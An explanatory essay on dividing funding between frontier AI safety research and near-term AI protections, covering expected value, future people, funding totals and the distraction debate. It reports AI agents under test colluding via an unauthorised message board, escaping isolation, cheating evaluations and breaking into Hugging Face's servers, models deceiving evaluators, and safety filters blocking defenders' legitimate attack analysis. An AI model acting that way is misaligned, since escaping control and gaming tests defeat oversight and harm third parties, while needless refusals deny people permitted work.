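# Dividing money between frontier AI safety research and near-term AI protections: who benefits, and who has a claim

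## What is being divided, and between which groups of people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people, and many researchers think more capable systems could do damage from which no society would recover. Foundations, governments and companies fund work on both problems, but they rarely have enough money for all of it.

A hypothetical foundation has $10 million to give and two applicants. One is a research team that studies whether advanced AI models can deceive their developers by behaving well during testing and differently afterward. The other is a legal-aid service whose clients include people who lost a job or a loan to a faulty automated decision and people whose faces appear in sexual deepfakes (fabricated pornographic images or videos of real people). Both applicants work on real problems. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington State's public affairs broadcaster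 TVW, mentions reports of models trying to deceive evaluators in controlled simulations. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists hiring prospects, credit scores and criminal records among the things that biased automated decisions can damage.

The research team does frontier AI safety research, meaning work to find and prevent severe or catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems, including systems not yet built. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, supports three kinds of this work. Its *AI Program Update* (2025) lists them as technical research on making advanced systems trustworthy and controllable, policy work on how companies should develop them, and "capacity building", which mostly means bringing more people into the field. Part of the funder's reasoning is that preventing a catastrophe is a public good.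 Everybody gains from it whether or not they paid, so customers have little reason to pay for it, and a company racing its rivals has a reason to skimp on it.

Near-term protections are the rules, enforcement, services and research that shield people from harms AI already causes. Examples include the legal-aid service, a regulator's audit of hiring software for discrimination, and a fraud team that helps people whom criminals have tricked with a cloned voice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. One entry can cover a single person or a whole city, so the count is a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

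Money is the easiest scarce resource to divide. Skilled people are harder to divide because a specialist in the inner workings of language models cannot take over a deepfake victim's lawsuit, though a good policy lawyer might work on either side. A regulator who spends a week on testing rules for frontier models can't spend that week on complaints about credit scoring. Political attention is scarce too. The pollster David Shor, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, reported in autumn 2026 that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

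The opportunity cost of a choice is the best alternative it rules out. Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* gives the example that resources used to prepare for future pandemics cannot also treat today's preventable diseases. The cost is just as direct for a foundation dividing a fixed $10 million between frontier AI safety research and near-term protections, because it cannot spend the same dollar on both. It is less clear across society as a whole, and Bristow and colleagues describe a dispute over how much, if at all, the two kinds of AI work compete for the same resources.

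The usual tool for comparing a likely small gain with an unlikely large one is expected value, which multiplies the size of a gain by its probability. Suppose that every loss at stake is equally bad, and take some invented figures:

- Legal aid has a 90% chance of sparing 2,000 people a serious loss: 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800 people.
- Deception research has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 30 million people: 0.0001 × 30,000,000 = 3,000 people.

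On these numbers, the research has the larger expected gain. If its chance of success is 1 in 100,000, its expected gain drops to 300 people, and that of legal aid is six times as large. The foundation has no experiment that could distinguish between those two probabilities, so the ranking depends on a judgement it cannot check.

The sum also leaves out who receives the gain, which is a question of distributive justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes the subject as the argument over which distributions of benefits and burdens, and which institutions producing them, are morally preferable. Theories differ over what to distribute, to whom and on what basis. A utilitarian foundation would seek the greatest total welfare, while one that followed the philosopher John Rawls would first ask what its grant did for the least advantaged. Keeping last year's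 split would not be neutral, because keeping an existing distribution is also a position on distributive justice. However, the entry deals mainly with individuals within one society, and some of the people the $10 million might help have not been born.

### Four groups of possible beneficiaries

*People already harmed* are the easiest to describe. The woman in the deepfake and the man the software rejected have names, and they can tell the foundation what happened and what would put it right.

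*Living people at risk who cannot yet be identified* are far more numerous. Somebody will lose their savings next year to a scammer using a cloned voice, and nobody knows who. Philosophers call such people statistical persons. Both applicants could help them. A successful lawsuit may deter the next careless lender, and research on deception may protect people whom a deceptive AI system would otherwise have harmed. So legal aid could help more people than identified victims, and safety research could help people alive today as well as those in the distant future.

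*People who will be born whatever we do* are the victims in an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. A lazy technician fails to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands. If he had checked the tank, the same people would have been born and would have escaped the disaster. The fact that they did not yet exist when he skipped the check does not excuse him. Parfit compares this to leaving a man-trap on one's land that maims a five-year-old ten years later.

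*People whose existence depends on what we do* are the difficult case because of the non-identity problem. Parfit imagines a community that picks the riskier of two energy policies because it gives a slightly higher standard of living for two centuries, after which it causes a catastrophe. A change in living standards changes whom people marry and when they conceive, and a child conceived a month later grows from different cells and is a different child. For example, the British miners' strike of 1974 made television close down an hour early, which shifted the timing of thousands of conceptions. Parfit thinks it plausible that after two hundred years nobody alive would have been born under the other policy. If the victims would never have lived under the safer policy, and their lives are worth living despite the catastrophe, then the risky policy has not made any of them worse off.

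Which of these last two groups a person belongs to depends largely on when they will be born. A child due next spring will be born whichever applicant gets the money. But if a policy changed how fast AI spread through workplaces and homes, hardly anyone born in 2200 would have been born without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* notes that even a split-second delay would probably lead to a different sperm cell and so a different person. The group of people who are sure to be born either way is therefore smaller than it seems, and most of them will be born soon. Extinction is a different case, because no other people would be born in place of those who would have lived.

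Parfit tested whether it matters which of the two groups a future beneficiary belongs to by imagining two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. Each would mean 1,000 fewer children a year born with a certain handicap. The first treats women during pregnancy, so the same children are born without the handicap. The second advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so different, healthy children are born instead. Someone could later complain that the decision left them worse off only if the first programme lost its funding. Parfit was still inclined to judge the programmes equally worthwhile, though he admitted that some people he knew did not share this intuition.

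Arguments about future people also use the term existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that the extinction has to be premature, since humanity will end eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe. Humanity could also survive but permanently lose its prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes the example of a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove, and separates all existential outcomes from catastrophes after which civilisation could recover.

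Longtermism, as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe it in *Essays on Longtermism*, is roughly the view that positively influencing the long-term future, over thousands or even millions of years, is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that the effect on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses an example to show how counting future people can change a donor's choice. Suppose poverty is a tenth as bad as death, and a donor can either lift 1 billion people out of it for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people alive. Each option is worth 100 million deaths averted, so a donor who counts only the living should be indifferent. A donor who also counts the people who would never be born because of the war will prefer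 to prevent it. The post concedes that it includes a certain cure for poverty only to make the two options equal, and that real donors are almost never offered one.

The longtermist case for funding AI safety also depends on which risks are greatest. Many longtermists name AI as the leading source of existential risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that if the arguments for that view are weak, it becomes relatively more attractive to fund work on AI's present harms, poverty and global health.

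### Why "near-term against long-term" is a poor label

People who write about this division often call it a contest between near-term and long-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed the definitions in use and found that they mix four separate dimensions: which AI systems cause the harm, when its impact occurs, how certain that impact is and how extreme it is. Each is a matter of degree. Placing four harms roughly on these dimensions shows how easily the dimensions can vary independently.

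| Harm | Which systems | When | How certain | How extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An automated system wrongly refuses a loan | Current | Now | Well documented | One household at a time |
| Biased algorithms make inequality irreversible | Current | Over decades | Speculative | A whole society |
| A frontier model under test breaks into a real company | Most capable current ones | Now | Reported cases | Limited so far |
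| AI beyond human control causes extinction | More advanced | Disputed | Disputed | Everyone |

Only the loan and the extinction fit the popular labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers would neglect cases like lasting inequality, and their own work addresses such cases by studying the later effects of systems not far from today's. The break-ins are newer, and TVW mentions frontier models that got out of containment and hacked into real companies, so they are a present harm from the same systems that safety researchers study.

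Unclear labels have also led to confused arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI with survey data showing that experts did not expect it soon. But two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the real disagreement as being about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to achieve anything.

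The most common mistake is to confuse when a harm comes with how certain it is. The Carnegie Council passage on opportunity cost contrasts "certain gains" for people alive now with "uncertain gains" for future generations, as though earlier gains were always more certain. But a catastrophe in 2028 would be soon and is uncertain, while copies of today's deepfakes will quite likely still be circulating in 2045. Halving a harm's probability halves its expected size, but delaying the same harm by ten years does not change it unless the funder decides to count later harms for less, a decision that needs its own defence.

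Open Philanthropy stopped calling one of its portfolios "near-termist" because the word gave the inaccurate impression that the work did not value future generations. It described the difference between that portfolio's team and its longtermist team as mainly one of evidence. The first team gave more weight to precedent and track record and expected recognisable results within about ten years, while the longtermist team backed projects whose key premises might not become clear for decades. Someone could take either side of this disagreement about how to give money away while caring equally about people in every century.

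The people in the debate don't divide neatly into two groups either. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay from autumn 2026, rejects both longtermism and the case for existential risk from AI. It also argues that governments badly underfund defences against catastrophe, and cites a 2019 estimate that adequate pandemic preparedness would cost most countries only $1–2 per person a year. Someone with these views might turn down both of the foundation's applicants and fund biosecurity instead. The term "near-term protections" is accurate only if it refers to harms that have already begun. As Bristow and colleagues note, bias and discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future, while a failure to control AI could do significant harm within a decade.

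An AI catastrophe within the next few years would strike people who are alive now. The 2022 forum post told readers under about 50 that misaligned AI might kill them and everyone they know. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* compares this risk to a new malaria parasite. If researchers working on bed nets found one likely to wipe out humanity within living people's lifetimes, they would need to persuade the public that it was real, but nobody would need a theory about the year 30,000 to see why it mattered.

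Some experts think AI could cause severe harm within a few years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. Their mean estimate was 16.6% for harm from competitive races between developers or states, and 12.8% for harm from false or misleading information, a commonly cited "near-term" problem. The margins of error overlap. These figures are opinions rather than measured frequencies, and catastrophic harm need not mean extinction, but they make it hard to treat one risk as present and the other as far in the future.

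Someone who counts only living people need not fund the deception team. A comment in the forum discussion *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* argues that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk probably does much more good than later billions, so a later donor who cares only about living people could reasonably choose malaria nets.

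## How much does each side get, and does one take from the other?

If the first billion dollars spent on existential risk does more good than later billions, a donor needs to know how much funders have already given. The published totals don't show this clearly, because they mix past grants, unpaid pledges and projections of future giving. Many also include causes unrelated to AI.

### Money for frontier AI safety research

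Coefficient Giving publishes more about its spending than most funders in this field. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. Smith (2026), who interviewed Berger for *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that it was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026.

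Neither figure is a total for AI safety, because Coefficient also funds global health, vaccine research, pandemic preparedness and farm animal welfare. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health and poverty charities, to $1 billion, as KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports. If all of that counts toward the $2 billion, the other $1 billion is split between AI safety and every remaining cause.

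Individual grants give a firmer idea of scale. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Observer, a news site, reports that Coefficient has also committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that will research how to align AI systems with human interests. That is Coefficient's biggest technical safety grant so far, though Resolution may receive less than the full amount.

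Coefficient is also looking for people to start new organisations. Its Project Tailwind, which the blog Astral Codex Ten advertised in September 2026, offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. These are offers, so they don't count as money spent.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to OpenAI, has promised far more. In October 2025 it announced an initial $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience" combined, without saying how much each would get. Governments, including those of Britain and the United States, also fund AI safety institutes, though Berger told Smith that these have had trouble keeping staff. AI companies also spend money on their own safety teams.

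Fortune (2025) reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of the field, had traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a few donors. The donors included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Her October 2026 map totals about $2.9 billion, but it combines grants, pledges and projections, so the two totals do not show that spending almost tripled in a year.

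### Money for near-term protections

Much of the money that protects people from present AI harms is not labelled as AI spending, whereas funding for safety research nearly always is. A police officer who investigates a cloned-voice scam probably works in a general fraud unit. A regulator that hears complaints about automated loan refusals also hears complaints about human loan officers. A child-protection hotline that removes AI-generated abuse images also removes photographs. A total that includes only labelled money will therefore make near-term protections look less well funded than they are. Working out the AI share of these general budgets would require deciding which cases count.

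The largest labelled pledge from traditional foundations probably comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes MacArthur and the Omidyar Network. In October 2025 it promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. The money is for democracy, education, culture, work and security, so only part of it will go to people whom AI has harmed.

The same problem affects smaller gifts. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) lists several announced by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) has announced others.

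| Gift | Amount | Status | Does it protect people from harms AI already causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman to a fund for AI ethics and governance, 2017 (Observer) | $10 million | Given | Yes, through research on bias and accountability |
| Anthropic's programme on AI and work (Canelakes) | $200 million | Committed | Partly: it will study effects on jobs as well as address them |
| Anthropic's Claude Corps (Canelakes) | $150 million | Pledged | No: it places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI |
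| Anthropic to San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits (Canelakes) | $50 million | Pledged; first $500,000 given | No: the first recipients include a food bank and a winter shelter |
| Hewlett's grants on emerging technology (Hewlett Foundation) | $10 million | Announced | Partly: one grantee works on defences against deepfakes, but the grants also cover biotechnology and quantum computing |

Among philanthropic grants labelled for one side or the other, those for frontier safety appear to be larger. The Resolution commitment could exceed Humanity AI's average annual funding. But these figures can't show which side society spends more on overall, because they leave out the courts, police forces and regulators that provide much of the near-term protection.

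### How the stock market came into it

Berger told Smith that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He was rounding up a figure from a model by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. She estimated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners spent 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion. That total covers all charitable causes, and Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much of it Coefficient would handle.

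The forecast assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both list their shares in 2026, but only Anthropic did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December the expected date had moved to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). OpenAI had also cut the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it hoped.

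Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November. Canelakes describes an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that the company's charitable commitments were worth about $156 billion when the shares stood at roughly $95. The estimate has three parts:

- Anthropic had put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. At $95 each they were worth about $80 billion.
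- Employees had pledged shares worth about $23 billion.
- Anthropic had promised to match those pledges, with three shares for each one from longer-serving staff and one for one from newer staff. The match came to about $53 billion.

The commitments consist entirely of shares, so each dollar change in the share price changes their value by about $1.64 billion. By 23 November the price had fallen to $87.64 and the commitments were worth about $144 billion. The lost $12 billion was six times what Coefficient expected to give away in 2026. It was a loss of capital rather than of a year's grants, but donors who spend 10% of their capital a year would still give $1.2 billion less annually. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS, noted that the shares dropped below their original $83 on 24 November.

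Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the original price. The company's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money. They may have to wait up to a year before selling, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for payouts. So the listing created a large amount of potential charity, but little of it could reach safety researchers or fraud victims by the end of 2026.

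The listing also made it easier to see how far safety funders depend on the companies whose products they worry about. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally, according to a spokesperson quoted by KSL. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack essay, points out that he is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety, but notes that SaferAI has downgraded companies three times.

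Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI now depends on what frontier AI companies are worth. If a serious accident halved Anthropic's share price, governments would immediately want more independent investigators, just when the donors who pay for them had lost half their money. A law that made AI safer by slowing its sale could also cost its own supporters money. This exposure makes the funders' budgets less reliable, whether or not their financial interests discredit their arguments.

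The danger is limited because Good Ventures, the foundation that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's charitable wealth, has about $10 billion, enough to cover $2 billion a year for five years even if its investments earn nothing. Coefficient has also been finding other donors, who supplied over $200 million in 2025, according to Tuna in an interview published by Stanford PACS. Those donors would reduce the exposure only if their wealth came from outside AI.

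Near-term protections share this dependence. The largest gift in the table above comes from Anthropic, which may become less willing to fund research on unemployment if its shares collapse.

### The distraction argument

Many critics think money is only part of the problem and argue that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from the damage AI is doing today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also said apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article adds that rich countries' worries about extinction draw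 investment into a digital economy whose present burdens fall on poorer countries.

Since critics have mostly made this case in newspapers and interviews, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects.
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
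   - AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their proposed laws on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Their answers mostly go against the critics. The team is not neutral, since co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

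Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for this growth than fear of extinction. It attracted investors and also alarmed people, so hype and worry could have grown together without either causing the other. More investment might also pay for work on present harms.

Executives are also prominent in policy debates. Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the best-known statement on extinction risk alongside executives, and that large companies had political influence long before anyone worried about AI. Tobacco and energy firms usually used that influence to play down risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who lobby for self-regulation could draw attention away from current harms, but they attribute this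 to ordinary commercial incentives.

On the third effect, Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies preferred to discuss the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that it had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks, which a company trying to draw attention to those risks would have little reason to do. This evidence is now dated, because company leaders plainly do discuss future dangers in public. In September 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported that Altman and the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had agreed to "pace the frontier" of AI. Critics would still need to show that the companies do less about deepfakes as a result.

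The paper uses California as an example of the effect on lawmakers. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples refute the claim that politicians had abandoned current harms. They are weaker evidence that no distraction occurred, because nobody knows how many more bills on current harms would have passed without the catastrophic-risk bill. In 2025, Newsom signed a narrower law on frontier models, so his veto no longer represents California's position.

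The second premise assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed. Swoboda and colleagues say this is not always true, and suggest that rules on today's systems may also reduce the chance of a later catastrophe. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, a company that spends its effort on removing biased and toxic text from training data may do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

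They also rely on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who found that searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown while concern about existential risk rose, and that AI ethics organisations were still attracting money. But safety could have taken money from ethics even if funding for both grew. Suppose that ethics groups and safety groups each receive $10 million one year, and that ethics groups receive $11 million and safety groups $29 million the next. Ethics funding has grown by 10%, while its share has fallen from 50% to 27.5%. These totals don't show whether ethics groups lost or gained money because of safety's popularity. Without it, they might have received $15 million because ChatGPT had raised interest in AI, or only $9 million because fewer people were frightened.

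Even if talk of extinction does draw attention away from biased lending, the argument also doesn't settle what to fund. A fire alarm distracts people from a meeting, but that is a reason to switch it off only if there is no fire. A critic must still show that biased lending deserves the attention more.

### Public attention and legislators' time

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

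Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

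As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential disasters, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third could have been chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

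One result in the second study did favour the critics. The existential headlines lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so luck alone would make a few results look significant. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third study, ratings on the same question rose by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Participants in that study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

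This is good evidence that a few alarming articles do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about whether these risks compete for limited attention, because participants could give both extinction and deepfakes the highest rating, while a newspaper has limited space to cover them. Participants also answered soon after reading five headlines, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage.

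Making people choose among risks better reflects real scarcity. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked participants to pick their three main concerns from 24 risks. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, then centralised power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities tied at 21.6%. No risk came close to a majority, and the top five include problems that both sides work on, so concern about existential risk does not seem to have crowded out concern about disinformation among these experts.

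Neither study measured what governments do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open how institutions set agendas, distribute funding and direct regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The experimental findings and this argument could both be right. Voters might care as much as ever about unfair hiring software while a ministry moves its best official from regulating that software to working on frontier models.

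Legislators' time is as limited as regulators', but a single law may serve both frontier safety and near-term protection, for instance by requiring companies to report serious incidents of any kind. The examples from California and the Biden administration show lawmakers pursuing both. Finding out whether one displaced the other would require comparing similar legislatures with different exposure to existential-risk campaigns.

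Safety funding could also hurt near-term protections by giving opponents a way to discredit concerns about AI in general. Fortune reported that in a November 2025 post, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research on donors to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. A lawmaker who believed him might dismiss a complaint about biased hiring along with a warning about extinction. This damage is plausible, but Sacks's post is evidence only that someone tried to cause it.

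### Researchers

Ethics and safety researchers rarely discuss each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and individual researchers, all dating from July 2025 or earlier. They used a language model to score all but 19 of the papers on how directly each engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas.

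It classed 95.4% of the papers as not engaging with the other field. Among the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to a separate agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32, fewer than 1% of all the papers, attacked the other side. Ethics papers were more likely to attack, while safety papers were more likely to coexist or connect.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe being "disengaged" as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, but their scores don't measure intent. Someone who writes about racial bias in loan software may leave out extinction because it is irrelevant to the loan. Ethics papers focus more on injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers focus more on anticipating what capable systems might do. The two fields also share several problems, including opaque systems, results that other researchers cannot reproduce, and weak governance. A researcher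 who makes AI decisions easier to inspect could help both the rejected loan applicant and the deception team.

Competition for people would show up in careers and salaries, so papers reveal little about it. The limited evidence suggests that safety organisations recruit widely. Astral Codex Ten describes a planned Mathematical AI Safety Institute that hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to employ up to 100 that September. If these mathematicians would otherwise have done mathematical research, hiring them takes people from mathematics rather than from near-term protections, such as those against deepfakes.

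Conflict is more likely over policy specialists and engineers, because public agencies need them too. Berger argues that philanthropy can train people whom regulators will later hire. That may happen, but a nonprofit with a $36 million grant can also outbid a regulator for someone who might have audited hiring software. The staffing troubles he mentioned at government institutes could be due to nonprofits outbidding them, low public salaries, or competition from the AI companies.

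### Donors

The trade-off is easiest to see in money, but it may matter least there. Defenders of safety funding can reply that the total amount of funding isn't fixed. Coefficient's giving has roughly doubled in a year, and the listings could bring in sums that no existing charity has planned for. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes Ransohoff's warning that enough new money to support the equivalent of 100 GiveWells will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. If so, both sides will run out of good projects and capable staff before they run out of donors.

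Some work also serves both purposes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. On this view, a grant against disinformation could also help a society respond to a pandemic or avoid a war. The paper proposes mechanisms but doesn't estimate their strength, so it supports looking for such grants but can't help a donor predict how much they would achieve.

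The "no fixed pie" reply is about total funding, but each grant comes out of a particular funder's budget. Hewlett's $10 million had to cover the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies; the security think tank RAND; and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. However much philanthropy grew that year, an extra dollar for one of them had to come from the others or from elsewhere in Hewlett's budget. If the hypothetical foundation had $20 million instead of $10 million, it could give $10 million each to the deception team and the legal-aid service. The larger budget would make the sacrifice easier to bear, but legal aid would still receive $10 million less than it could have.

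Who bears that sacrifice depends on what the donor would have funded instead. Coefficient's other large causes are global health, science and animals, so a dollar it moves into AI safety probably comes from a malaria programme or a chicken welfare campaign, and was unlikely to reach a deepfake victim anyway. At a foundation that already funds civil rights work, the same dollar might well have paid for the victim's lawyer.

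Donors also respond to one another. Berger told Smith that Coefficient does not spend more on American democracy partly because others already fund it. Astral Codex Ten similarly told its readers that billionaires had most of the obvious safety causes covered, so small donors could do more for partisan groups and candidates that cannot accept some kinds of institutional money. When donors reason like this, one donor's heavy spending on safety can push others toward near-term protections.

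The foundation with $10 million therefore needs to know what would happen to the deception team without its grant. If Coefficient would have paid for the team anyway, the grant would mostly free Coefficient's money for something else, possibly vaccines, and the legal-aid service would still be $10 million short.

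## Who actually benefits from each kind of spending?

What would have happened without the grant is only part of what the foundation must find out before it can say whom its $10 million helped. Tracing the benefit takes five steps:

1. Who receives the money? Usually it goes to researchers, lawyers and landlords, who are seldom the people the donor has in mind.
2. What does the money produce? It might be a report, a court ruling or a deleted picture.
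3. Who uses the product? A report that no developer or regulator reads changes nothing.
4. Whose risk or harm changes, by how much, and when?
5. Who would have got the same help anyway? Those people don't count toward the gain.

Suppose the legal-aid service spends $1 million and wins back benefits for 200 people, but volunteers from a law firm would otherwise have won 60 of those cases. The grant has then helped 140 more people than would have been helped without it, at about $7,100 each rather than $5,000. But if the volunteers use the time this frees up to win 60 other cases, the figure goes back up to 200.

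For research, the fourth step usually gives a probability. If the deception team cuts the chance of an accident that would harm 10,000 people from 3% to 2%, it spares 100 people on average. Nobody could list those 100, because the accident either harms all 10,000 or doesn't happen.

### Redwood Research and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website stores AI models and the datasets people use to train and test them. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later, Fortune (2026) reported.

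OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, but SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that they used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI for running its models.

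Redwood could do this without charging because donors cover its costs. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave it grants totalling $9.42 million, and later another $10.7 million over 18 months. With the $36 million from November 2025, that makes about $56 million. Very little of that can have gone to this investigation, so it would be wrong to weigh the whole sum against one report.

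The report describes about 1,200 agents using an unauthorised message board, of which some 700 joined the attack. Who gained from knowing this?

Hugging Face itself gained little, because it had already dealt with the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company had detected the attack, closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced the affected passwords and keys. It did all this before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Its later gains came from OpenAI, which told it where the attack had come from. Alexander Martin, a journalist at Recorded Future News, reported that OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to models without the usual safety filters.

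That access mattered because safety filters, which are meant to protect the public, had slowed down the victim's defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the filters couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, so they blocked the requests. The company had to switch to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run.

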